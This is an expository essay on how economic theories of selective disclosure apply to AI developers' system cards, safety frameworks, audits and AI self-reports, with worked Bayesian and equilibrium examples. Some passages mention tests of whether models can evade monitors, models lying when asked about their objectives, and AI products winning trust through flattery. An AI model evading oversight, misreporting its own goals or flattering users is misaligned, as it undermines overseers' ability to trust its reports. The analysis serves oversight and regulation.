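# What Silence Reveals When AI Systems and Developers Choose What to Report

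## What is selective reporting, and what can a reader check?

Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others, without stating anything false. Sellers do it, and so do researchers who don't publish their failed experiments. AI developers can do it whenever they release a model and decide which safety tests to describe.

Suppose a developer releases a new language model and reports the results of two tests for dangerous capabilities in a safety document. In the first test, the model gave novices little help towards making a biological weapon. In the second, it failed to break into well-defended computer networks. Both results are true and reassuring. Developers of similar models usually also test whether the model can evade the people and software that monitor it, but this developer doesn't mention such a test. It may not have run one, or it may have run one and disliked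 the result. It may also have got a good result and left it out because the details might help someone misuse the model. A regulator reading the document can't tell which of these happened, but still has to decide what to do.

Published records contain gaps like this. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviews the public documentation of 14 image and video generators. For OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the reviewers found an evaluation of explicit sexual content but none focused on children or child sexual abuse material. They also warn that missing documentation doesn't prove that safety measures are missing.

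Economists have studied such situations since about 1980, mostly between sellers and buyers, and their terms apply here too. The sender is the party that may hold information and chooses what to report. Here, the sender is a developer, or an AI system that someone has asked about its own conduct. The receiver, such as a regulator, auditor or user, reads the report or notices its absence, and then acts. The receiver wants to know the quality, written x, such as how safe a model is on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

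In the simplest models, the sender wants the receiver to believe x is high, whatever its true value. This seems about right for companies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) defends safety documentation but acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably. The assumption fits AI systems less well, because a system's aims in reporting are often part of what the receiver is trying to find out.

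### Lying, withholding and vagueness

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, treated a report as a set of possibilities that the sender says contains the truth. If a model's true quality is 0.7, "exactly 0.7" is a precise report, and "at least 0.5" is vague but true. "Somewhere between 0 and 1" is also true but gives the receiver no information, so it is equivalent to silence. "At least 0.9" is a lie because it excludes the true value.

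Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, drew the same distinctions using a diamond that weighs one ounce. A seller who says it weighs at least half an ounce is truthful, and so is a seller who says nothing, but a seller who claims two ounces is lying. Grossman used the example to separate laws against fraud, which forbid the two-ounce claim, from disclosure laws, which would force the silent seller to speak. A developer that obeys a law against fraud can still leave out the third test, or state only that the model "stayed below the danger threshold", which is true whether the model is just under the threshold or far below it.

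Choosing what to compare is another way to withhold information. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. Every figure on such a chart may be correct, but the buyer can't tell from it how the furnace compares with the models left out.

### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

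How much a receiver can learn from a report depends first on whether the receiver can check it. Cheap talk is a claim that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes cheap talk between a better-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both, and shows that the sender reveals only which of several bands the truth falls in.

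Their standard example shows why. Let x be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to x, the sender wants the action to be x + 1/20, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one it wants. If the receiver believed exact claims, every sender would overstate x by 1/20, so exact claims cannot stay credible. The sender can still communicate credibly with three coarse messages: "low" for x below 2/15, "middle" for x from 2/15 to 7/15, and "high" for x above 7/15. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its band, which is 0.30 for "middle" and about 0.73 for "high". A sender with x at 7/15 (about 0.47) wants an action of about 0.52, which is halfway between those two responses, so this sender is indifferent between the two messages. Senders with lower x prefer "middle" to "high",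 and those with higher x prefer "high".

With this gap between the two parties' wishes, no division into more than three bands is stable. If the gap grows to 1/4, messages convey no information. The same is true of uncheckable messages from a developer that wants to look as safe as possible whatever the truth is, because if one phrase earned more trust than another, every such developer would use it.

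In verifiable disclosure, the receiver can check the report, so the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Economists also call such a report hard evidence. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) require a message to contain the truth, though not necessarily the whole truth. In Grossman's examples, a buyer can count the oranges in a box or weigh a diamond, but a patient cannot check the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", largely because "best" is too vague to test. Even a precise account of the doctor's skill might be useless to the patient, who would need years of medical training to follow it. Similarly, a reader may be unable to check much of the technical evidence about AI, even when an expert could.

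Most real reports fall somewhere between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats these as the ends of a continuum, along which lying is possible but deterred, for example by a penalty after a random audit, the labour of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. In the model, senders exaggerate and receivers discount what they hear, and claims move closer to the truth as the deterrents grow stronger.

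In a third model, Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits, before learning the truth, to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. In cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, the sender learns the truth first and then picks whatever message suits it.

### What silence does to a belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, applies to silence as it does to anything else a receiver observes. Suppose 100 developers each release one model, and 60 of the models are safe (x = 1) and 40 are unsafe (x = 0). The third test tells the two apart perfectly, but a quarter of the developers in each group never ran it. Those who did run it publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones.

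The silent developers are then the 15 with safe models and no result, the 10 with unsafe models and no result, and the 30 that are hiding a bad one. That makes 55, of which 15 have safe models. In symbols:

P(safe | silence) = P(silence | safe) × P(safe) / P(silence) = (0.25 × 0.6) / 0.55 ≈ 0.27

Before reading the document, the regulator should have put the chance that the model is safe at 60 percent. The document's silence lowers that chance to about 27 percent, which is still well short of proof that the model is unsafe.

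The example is also what economists call an equilibrium, in which each sender does the best it can given how receivers interpret reports and silence, and receivers interpret them correctly given what senders do. A developer with a good result gains by publishing it, because the regulator's estimate that the model is safe becomes 100 percent instead of 27 percent. A developer with a bad result gains by hiding it, because the estimate is then 27 percent instead of 0. The regulator's estimate is correct, because 27 percent of the models whose developers stay silent are in fact safe. If the regulator ignored the silence and stayed at 60 percent, this would no longer be an equilibrium, because the senders would behave exactly as before and the regulator's estimate would be wrong.

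The answer depends heavily on why developers are silent. If all 100 had run the test, every safe one would publish, so silence would always mean an unsafe result. This is the simplest case of what economists call unraveling, in which every sender except the worst ends up disclosing. If developers left results out for reasons unrelated to the results, silence would carry no information and the estimate would stay at 60 percent.

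### What developers and AI systems publish

A system card (or model card) is the document in which a developer describes a model, the tests it ran and the conclusions it drew. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers a set of pre-release evaluations and gives summary judgements, such as that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Readers can check some of this more easily than the rest. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a test whose questions are public, but readers must take the developer's word for a score on a private test. A summary judgement like the one quoted is somewhat like the case of the ulcer doctor. Cards also change after release, so a result missing at launch may only be delayed. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) logged a revision on September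 22, nineteen days after launch, that added results on updated versions of some alignment tests.

A safety framework states in advance which capabilities a developer regards as dangerous, at what level, and what the developer will do when a model reaches that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework, and that OpenAI strengthened its protections accordingly. A reader can check the text of a framework and any changes to it, but it is much harder to see from outside whether the company follows it. If the framework names the tests a developer intends to run, a reader can compare the system card with that list and find what is missing. The regulator in the opening example had no such list and could judge the developer's silence only by the habits of other developers.

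The law makes some of these documents easier to check. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so lying carries a penalty of the kind Kartik describes. Developers can still be vague in their summaries.

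*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or a company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a third-party assessment that does both, with deep access to non-public information. The paper grades audits on four levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, which it called the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception, but the top two levels were not yet feasible.

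Outside evaluation is the closest thing to verifiable disclosure, but it does not end selective reporting. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

An AI self-report is a system's account of what it did, knows or intends. A receiver who holds the logs can check the system's account of its actions, such as which files it changed. Accounts of what it knows or intends are among the hardest to check. Li (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, writes that the main weakness of questioning models about their objectives is that they can lie. Even if a model is honest, that is not enough reason to believe what it says about itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) requires such claims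 to be accurate and to be caused by what they describe. A model could meet the first condition without meeting the second if it had learned a description that happens to be true.

How verifiable a report is depends partly on who reads it. If a model says it ran all the tests in a software project, an engineer with the logs can check the claim, but a customer without them can't. Users may not notice this difference. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can profit from cues of trustworthiness, such as a flattering manner, instead of output that users can verify, and that users who confuse the two come to trust the system more with repeated use.

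Milgrom acknowledged that his result requires, in effect, that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Few readers of a system card can do that. The first question is therefore when silence fully reveals the withheld information. The second is what makes that result fail, and how much a reader can still infer when it does. The third is whether overseers would do better with certificates than with the narrative reports that fill much of a system card. A certificate is a statement that a model passed a named test, which someone other than the sender can check. The reader mostly has to take the claims in a narrative report on trust.

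## When does staying silent give everything away?

Silence reveals everything when every sender holds evidence that the reader can check, the reader knows this, and senders can show the evidence without expense or other burden. This result, called the unraveling theorem, also needs a few more assumptions, which are easier to see after a worked example.

Suppose every developer runs the same safety test and gets a score between 0 (worst) and 100, with all scores equally likely. A regulator knows that every developer has a score and can check any published score, but no developer has to publish. Each developer wants the regulator's estimate of its score to be as high as possible. The regulator's best estimate of a silent developer's score is the average score among all silent developers.

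If developers customarily publish only scores above 80, the silent developers have scores from 0 to 80, which average 40. The regulator therefore treats a silent developer that scored 70 as a 40, and the developer can correct this by publishing. So can every other developer between 40 and 80. Once they have all published, the silent scores run from 0 to 40 and average 20, so the developers between 20 and 40 publish too. The average falls to 10, then to 5, and after seven rounds only developers that scored below 1 are still silent.

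The same thing happens from any other starting point, and when scores are not evenly spread. If the number of developers at each score rose in proportion to the score, a silent group would average two-thirds of its top score. The cut-off would fall more slowly, from 80 to about 53, 36 and 24, but it would still approach 0. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their averages, an employer should expect 2.9 from a silent student, so everyone above 2.9 reveals theirs too, and the expectation drops to 2.45.

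These rounds are steps in an argument and don't have to actually take place. A developer that can follow the argument publishes immediately, even if its score is 5, because the regulator would take its silence to mean a worse score.

### The proof

The theorem holds for any spread of scores, and the proof is short. Suppose that in equilibrium developers with different scores stay silent. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer, v, is correct on average, so it equals the average of the silent scores. Since those scores differ, the best of them is higher than the average:

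v = average silent score < best silent score

The developer with the best score could publish it and raise the regulator's estimate from v to the true score. Silence is therefore not its best choice, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. So developers with different scores cannot all stay silent in equilibrium.

The remaining possibility is that only developers with one particular score stay silent, and that score must be the lowest. If only developers with a score of 30 kept quiet, the regulator would read silence as 30, and a developer with a score of 10 would keep quiet too. When everyone publishes and the regulator reads silence as 0, nobody can gain by hiding a score. A developer that scored 0 does equally well by publishing or staying silent, because the regulator learns its score either way.

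Milgrom's proof also covers vague reports. Suppose e(x) is the regulator's estimate after hearing from a developer whose true score is x. Every developer can prove its exact score, so none will accept a lower estimate, and e(x) is at least x for all of them. But the estimates are correct on average, so the average of e(x) equals the average of x. Since no estimate is too low and the average is right, none can be too high either, so every estimate equals the true score.

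### Where the result came from

The theorem grew out of the "lemons" problem in the used-car market. Buyers who can't judge a car will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars may leave the market. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered the alternative of having quality certified. Using examples from labour markets, he described a process that "unravels from the top down", because the participants furthest above the average gain most from certification. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, applied similar reasoning to company takeovers.

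Grossman then generalized the takeover result to product quality and showed that it doesn't depend on competition. He thought it was fairly obvious that good sellers would set themselves apart in a market with many sellers. He found it remarkable that a monopolist would also disclose everything, even when its customers had never dealt with it before and never would again. Those customers don't need a track record to interpret silence, because they can work out which kind of seller would profit from it.

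Milgrom modeled the argument as a game in which a salesman holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one. In one equilibrium of this game, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing informative, and neither can gain by changing course alone. Milgrom had to rule this out by requiring the buyer to act on whatever a report reveals, even if the buyer didn't expect that report. For AI, this means that a regulator that can't or won't respond to a published score gives developers no reason to publish one.

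### Vague but true statements

Developers can also say something true but imprecise, such as "the model passed most of our safety tests". *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) counts such statements as verifiable because the truth is among the possibilities they allow.

Readers can protect themselves by assuming the worst that is consistent with what the sender said. If a developer says it passed "most" of 100 tests, a sceptical reader assumes it passed 51, the fewest that "most" allows. A developer that passed 70 could have truthfully said "at least 70" and got a better response. Grossman gives the example of a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller promises on the label that it holds at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. In Milgrom's example, a buyer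 told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

Once senders expect readers to assume the lowest value a statement allows, vagueness no longer hides anything. Readers infer 70 from both "at least 70" and "exactly 70", so a developer can keep using the looser phrase without misleading anyone.

"Most" also leaves open which tests the model failed. Grossman treated quality as having many dimensions and ranked products by what a buyer would pay for each combination. By the same reasoning, a sceptical reader who hears that a model passed nine safety tests out of ten should assume that it failed the most important one, because a developer whose model had failed a minor test would have said which one it was.

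Assuming that silence hides the worst possible result is accurate only if senders expect that assumption. When developers published only scores above 80, those who stayed silent averaged 40. A regulator that assumed they had all scored 0 would have been too harsh on almost all of them, but would have given them a strong reason to publish.

### The assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions. For a developer's dangerous-capability test, they come to this:

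- The reader knows that the sender holds the evidence. The regulator would have to know that the developer ran the test and has a result, perhaps because an inspector was there. If the developer may never have run it, silence has an innocent explanation.
- Disclosure is free. Publishing the result would have to take no staff time and give no help to competitors or to people planning an attack. Grossman warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.
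- The reader can check what the sender discloses. The regulator, or an expert it trusts, would need enough access to rerun the test or inspect the records.
- Everyone knows which way the sender wants to push the reader's belief. The regulator would have to be sure that the developer wants its model to look harmless, although a company that sells models for security work may be proud of how well they break into networks.
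- The reader knows which question is open. The regulator would have to know that tests for evading oversight exist, because nobody notices the absence of a result they have never thought of.
- The reader is sceptical. The regulator would have to treat a missing result like the worst possible result, for instance by delaying the release, and developers would have to expect it to.

Grossman discussed the open question in a footnote about houses. If a buyer cares about a few specific facts, the buyer can ask about them, and the theorem applies. But a house can have so many possible defects that the buyer doesn't know what to ask, and a seller would find it far cheaper to name the one known defect than to prove that everything else works. Dangerous capabilities seem more like the house than the box of apples. A published list of expected tests makes the regulator more like the buyer who knows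 what to ask, at least for the dangers on the list.

Silence can reveal everything even when disclosures can't be checked perfectly. According to *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification*, De and Nabar argued in 1991 that certifiers who make mistakes would prevent unraveling. The note argues that when the model includes buyers' decisions about whether to buy, there is still an equilibrium in which sellers of different quality separate completely. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport the findings. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and ends up learning everything the sender discovered. So a small error rate in a safety test, or some room to distort the result, may not protect a developer that stays silent.

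Grossman showed that a warranty can substitute for disclosure when buyers can't check a seller's claims. It's hard to describe how well a car is built but easy to see whether it breaks down. A full warranty makes buyers indifferent to the car's quality, and they suspect a seller who offers less just as they would suspect one who says nothing. Every seller in his model therefore offers a full warranty. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for a specified kind of incident. This would work better for a data leak than for a catastrophe, because no company could pay full compensation for a catastrophe.

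### When the sender's wishes are less simple

The basic theorem assumes that every sender wants to push the reader's belief in the same direction. But in many situations, the response a sender wants most depends on what it knows. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) therefore replaces the assumption with more general conditions. The sceptical reading then needs a new definition, because it is no longer obvious which type of sender is the worst.

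*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) states the condition that Seidmann and Winter used. Every statement must have a "worst-case type", meaning that any sender who could truthfully make the statement would rather be known for what it is than be taken for that type. The reader can then attribute a vague statement to that type, so nobody gains by being vague. Suppose a developer wanted the regulator's estimate to be as close to 50 as possible, so as to look neither dangerous nor backward. If it said that its score was "between 40 and 90", a sceptical regulator would assume 90, the score in that range furthest from 50.

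Sometimes no worst-case type exists. For example, a government agency might award contracts to strong models and also restrict them. The developer of a weak model wants to look strong to win a contract, while the developer of a strong model already has enough customers and wants to look weak to avoid the restrictions. The strong model's developer will keep quiet if the agency takes silence as a sign of weakness, and the weak model's developer will keep quiet if the agency takes it as a sign of strength. If the agency's belief is somewhere in between, both have a reason to stay silent. The agency therefore can't force both to disclose by interpreting silence sceptically.

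Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, extended the analysis to groups whose members share evidence before they act, as in voting or competition between firms. They looked for equilibria in which everyone reveals everything and the others attribute any departure from full disclosure to a single type. For one class of games, they showed that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the available evidence is rich enough. In *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (2008), Mathis studied a sender that can prove only part of what it knows, and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium that separates every type. Partial proof is common in AI testing. For example, a developer may be able to prove that its model failed a hacking test under particular conditions, but not that the model can't hack.

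Under these conditions, full disclosure can be an equilibrium. The original theorem made the stronger claim that it is the only equilibrium. Ali and colleagues explain that this requires every group of senders giving the same message to include at least one that strictly prefers to be told apart from the others. Their paper studies settings where this requirement fails.

Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to them before the seller sets a price. If the value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, a seller who knows nothing more does best to charge $50. A buyer who values the product at $80 then gains $30 by staying silent, whereas proving the value would raise the price to $80 and eliminate the gain. It is an equilibrium for every buyer to stay silent. In another equilibrium, buyers with values below $50 prove only that their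 value is below $50, and pay $25 if they buy. Ali and colleagues show that almost any division of gains the informed party could achieve by committing to a disclosure rule in advance can also arise in equilibrium without that commitment. A developer would be in the buyer's position if a regulator used whatever it learned about the company's finances to demand as much safety spending as the company could afford. That regulator would be wrong to infer from silence that the company was rich or that it was poor.

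Unraveling can also fail when the sender's wishes are simple but the receiver has few choices. Titova and Zhang point out that in the classic papers, the receiver can respond in fine steps, such as buying slightly more of a slightly better product. If the receiver can only choose whether to buy, a high-quality sender may not mind being grouped with worse ones, as long as the receiver buys.

Suppose a regulator approves a model if it expects the safety score to be at least 60, with scores again spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every developer whose model scored 20 or more says only "at least 20", those scores average 60, and the regulator approves all the models. A developer whose model scored 95 has no reason to say more, because the model is already approved. This satisfies Titova and Zhang's conditions for an equilibrium, yet half of the approved models score below 60. Full disclosure is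 also an equilibrium, in which the regulator reads "at least 20" as 20 and refuses approval. Which equilibrium occurs depends on how developers expect the regulator to read a vague statement. The regulator could give high scorers a reason to disclose their scores, for example by inspecting models with higher published scores less often.

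## What changes when the sender may have nothing to report?

Unraveling works only if the reader knows that the sender has evidence, and a regulator often doesn't know whether a developer has any. A developer that never ran a test would struggle to prove it, because a test that never happened leaves no record. A developer that ran the test and got a bad result can therefore keep quiet and pass for one that never ran it.

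Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, built this doubt into a model of company managers to explain why they withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't hurt the business. Disclosing a forecast of annual earnings, for example, moves the share price but not the earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further.

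In the model, the sender has no evidence with probability p, and can't prove that it has none. Otherwise it knows x exactly and can prove it at no cost. The reader knows p but not whether the sender has evidence. A sender's chance of having evidence doesn't depend on x. The opening calculation, in which 25 of 100 developers had never run the third test, was an example of this model with only two levels of quality.

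As Smith points out, the probability p can cover senders that know the truth but can't credibly convey it, and senders that don't care what the reader thinks, as well as tests that nobody ran. A developer can't credibly convey what it knows if its only evidence is its engineers' impressions from using the AI system. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) include Dye's model in a broader one where each sender knows its own cost of disclosure but the reader can only guess at it. A sender with no evidence then behaves like one whose cost is too high for it to disclose at any quality.

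### Finding the threshold

The reader can't tell silent senders apart, so it gives them all the same estimate. An informed sender gets x if it discloses and that common estimate if it doesn't. It therefore discloses when x is higher than the estimate and stays silent when x is lower, which makes the estimate the disclosure threshold, T. In equilibrium the estimate is also correct on average, so it equals the average quality of the senders that stay silent:

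T = E[x | silence]

T affects both sides of this equation, because the threshold determines who stays silent, and the silent senders' quality determines the estimate.

Two groups stay silent. A fraction p of all senders have no evidence, and their average quality is the prior mean, μ, which is what the reader would expect of any sender before hearing from it. A further fraction, (1 − p)F(T), have evidence and hide it, where F(T) is the chance that quality is below T. Averaging over both groups gives:

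T = [pμ + (1 − p)F(T) × E[x | x < T]] / [p + (1 − p)F(T)]

Multiplying out and collecting terms turns this into:

p(μ − T) = (1 − p) × E[max(T − x, 0)]

The reader gives every silent sender the same estimate, T. The left side measures how much this underrates senders with no evidence, which deserve μ on average, and the right side measures how much it overrates senders that are hiding a result, which deserve x. The estimate is correct on average only if these errors cancel. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, similarly interpret Jung and Kwon's version of the equation as an expected downgrade that balances an expected upgrade.

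This form also shows why there is only one threshold. As T rises from the lowest possible quality, the left side falls steadily from a positive value to zero at T = μ, while the right side grows from zero. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one value of T, which lies below μ. If p increases, the left side becomes larger and the right side smaller at every value of T, so the threshold rises and more informed senders stay silent.

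Since T is always below μ, silence lowers the reader's estimate of the sender's quality unless the reader is certain that the sender has no evidence. For the same reason, a sender whose quality is average or better always discloses if it can.

### When quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1

If every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, μ is 1/2. The chance that x is below T is T, and the average gap between T and such an x is T/2, so the expectation on the right side is T²/2. The condition becomes:

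p(1/2 − T) = (1 − p)T²/2

Doubling both sides and moving the pT² term to the left gives p(1 − T)² = T². Taking square roots then gives:

T = √p / (1 + √p)

The share of all senders that stay silent is p + (1 − p)T, which simplifies to √p. Of these, the share hiding a result is (√p − p)/√p, or 1 − √p.

| Probability of no evidence (p) | Disclosure threshold (T) | Share of all senders that are silent | Share of silent senders hiding a result |
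|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

Among 100 developers with p at 0.25, 25 have no result and 75 have one. A third of those 75, or 25 developers, score below 1/3 and stay silent, and the other 50 publish. The regulator therefore faces 50 silent developers. The 25 with no result average 1/2, and the 25 hiding a result average 1/6. Together they average 1/3, which is the threshold.

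With 10,000 developers and p at 0.01, only 100 have no result, but another 900 have one and hide it. A tenth of the developers therefore say nothing, even though the regulator was almost certain that any given developer had a result.

A small doubt about whether the sender has a result is therefore enough to protect the worst senders. A silent developer with a score of 0 would get an estimate of 0 if there were no doubt, but it gets 0.09 if there is one chance in a hundred that it has no result. The difference is small, but a regulator that bans any model it rates below 0.05 would ban the developer's model in the first case and not in the second. The threshold also rises fastest when the doubt is near zero. The first percentage point of doubt raises it from 0 to 0.09, while going from 25 to 26 percent raises it by only 0.004.

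This protection lowers the ratings of developers that really have no result. At p = 0.01 their models average 0.5, but the regulator rates them at 0.09 because it can't tell them apart from the 900 developers that are withholding poor results.

The share of senders that disclose doesn't depend on how good the senders are as a group. If scores ran evenly from 60 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the threshold would move in proportion, and a share √p of senders would still be silent. Smith proves the equivalent result for the bell-shaped normal distribution and uses it to question the idea that more profitable firms should disclose more. On this theory, a developer with a strong reputation for safety has no extra reason to publish, because readers judge its silence against higher expectations. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that senders disclose more when readers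 process what they disclose with some error. A borderline sender benefits from these errors, because readers who can't tell exactly how good its result is still know that it was good enough to publish. With such errors, disclosure also becomes rarer as quality varies more widely.

### Where the model fits badly

Smith thinks the model suits drug companies, whose clinical trials produce verifiable results at times that outsiders can't predict. It suits earnings forecasts less well, since a firm almost always has some idea of its own earnings. AI testing includes both kinds of evidence. A months-long study of whether an AI model helps novices with laboratory work resembles a clinical trial. A standard hacking benchmark that a developer can run in a few hours is more like an earnings forecast, so a regulator could reasonably set p close to zero.

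Managers also publish bad news more often than the model predicts. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which estimated such models from data and found that they couldn't explain how often managers forecast bad results. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if the news comes out later. Developers could have the same motives, and if they do, their silence is less damning than the formulas imply.

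Some senders benefit from moving the reader's estimate in either direction. Gao and Lu, in *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure*, model an investor who researches a company and can bet on its shares rising or falling before publishing. Any large price movement is profitable, so the investor always discloses its first finding, even though the market doubts that it has one. But it may withhold further evidence that would make the finding look ordinary. In their example, receipts from a coffee chain show fewer items per order, which is bad news unless the chain is attracting new customers who buy less. If further evidence is only moderately reassuring, the investor leaves it out. An outside safety researcher who wins attention with any striking result may have similar incentives. A regulator could worry less about whether such a researcher is hiding the main finding and more about whether they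 are leaving out context.

### The lowest estimate that silence can justify

A sceptical reader who is sure that the sender has evidence assumes that a silent sender is the worst possible one. That assumption is too harsh when the sender may have nothing to report, so the reader uses T instead.

To see why, keep p at 0.25 and suppose developers customarily publish only results above some cut-off, whether or not this serves their interests. If the cut-off is 0, nobody hides anything, and silent developers average 0.50. Their average falls to 0.35 at a cut-off of 0.20 and 0.33 at 1/3, then rises to 0.35 at 0.50 and returns to 0.50 if nobody ever publishes. The average is lowest at 1/3, which is the equilibrium threshold.

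*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) established this result, the minimum principle. The silent group's average behaves like a class average, which falls when a below-average student joins and rises when an above-average one does. As the cut-off rises from 0, the developers that join the silent group are at first worse than its average and pull it down. Once the cut-off passes the average, the developers that join are better than the average and pull it up. The average is therefore lowest where the cut-off equals it, which is also the equilibrium condition.

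The principle also holds for more unusual customs, such as hiding only middling results. Under any custom, the silent group's average would fall if members above the average left and outsiders below it joined, until only the equilibrium group remained. So a regulator that knows p but doesn't know how developers decide what to publish can still treat T as the lowest possible average for silent developers.

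That guarantee depends on the assumption that having evidence is unrelated to quality. If developers with worrying models avoid testing them, senders with no evidence are also worse than average, and the floor is lower than T.

### How suspicion grows with time

So far the sender has had a single chance to disclose. In practice results arrive over weeks or months, and the reader's doubt shrinks as they do. Suppose that no developer has a result on the day it releases a model, and that the chance of still having none halves every two weeks. Suppose too that each developer always wants the regulator's current estimate to be as high as possible. The uniform formulas then apply week by week:

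| Weeks since release | Probability of no evidence (p) | Estimate for a silent developer (T) | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | none |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 3/4 |
| 12 | 1/64 | 1/9 | 7/8 |

Over these twelve weeks the regulator learns only that the developer is still silent, and its estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.11. A developer that scores 0.9 publishes immediately, since waiting would only lower the regulator's estimate. A developer that scores 0.25 in the second week stays silent, because the regulator's estimate for silent developers is still higher than that. In the seventh week that estimate drops to 0.25, and the developer publishes. Moderately bad results therefore come out late even if every test takes the same time, and the worst come out last or never.

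Lee and Marinovic (2023), in *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency*, study a version in which quality is either high or low and the sender can pay to get evidence sooner. The sender publishes good news at once and never publishes bad news. At first it doesn't pay for evidence, because the reader's opinion is close to its own. As the silence continues, the reader becomes more suspicious, and the gap widens between the reader's opinion and that of a sender with no evidence. Eventually that sender starts paying for evidence, hoping to find good news to publish. The reader expects this, so the reader's estimate of quality falls even faster while the sender stays silent.

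Growing suspicion can therefore push developers to test, but a fixed reporting deadline weakens that pressure. In Lee and Marinovic's model, a sender that must reveal everything on a set date stops looking for evidence shortly before that date, because little time remains for good news to help. The sender has to disclose any bad news it already holds at the deadline, but under some conditions the reader ends up with less information overall.

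### Why bad news comes in clusters

Companies in the same industry tend to issue profit warnings at about the same time, but their good news doesn't cluster. Acharya and his coauthors explain the difference with a model in which outsiders eventually learn something relevant to the sender's quality, such as the state of the market.

Suppose p is 0.25 and a developer is hiding a score of 0.3, just below the threshold of 1/3. An independent laboratory then shows that the current generation of models is weaker than people thought and that no model can score above 0.5. With quality now spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the threshold halves to 1/6. The hidden 0.3 is now relatively good, so the developer publishes it, as does every other developer hiding a score between 1/6 and 1/3. If the laboratory had reported good news instead, the estimate of silent developers' scores would have risen, giving them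 no new reason to publish.

Senders who expect outside news may also delay disclosure. As Acharya explains, a sender can't take a disclosure back, so publishing gives up the chance that the news will raise the reader's opinion higher than the disclosure would. Senders therefore hold back some good results too, and there can be a blackout in which no sender discloses anything voluntarily. A developer that goes quiet shortly before an independent evaluation may be waiting for this reason, so its silence is weaker evidence of a bad result.

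Jung and Kwon noticed that if outsiders discover bad news and a manager then releases information to show that things aren't as bad as people feared, investors can conclude that the manager had been withholding that information. Outsiders could conclude the same about a developer that responded to an incident by publishing a reassuring test result dated three months earlier.

### A safety report that comes weeks after release

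Suppose a developer releases a model in March and publishes its safety report six weeks later. How suspicious the regulator should be in the meantime depends on what usually causes delays. Most developers test a model before they release it, so the regulator may be fairly sure from the first day that results exist, but unsure whether the developer is ready to publish them. If every report takes three weeks to write, whatever it contains, the regulator can learn nothing from silence in those weeks. It should start to grow suspicious from about the fourth week.

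Once the report arrives, the delay no longer matters for the results the regulator can check. A verified score of 0.7 is as good in April as in March. But the delay can still affect how the regulator should treat results missing from the report. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Not only what but also when*, study a sender that may receive two pieces of evidence over two periods. Surprisingly, they find that if the sender discloses only one piece, the reader should think better of the sender when the disclosure comes later.

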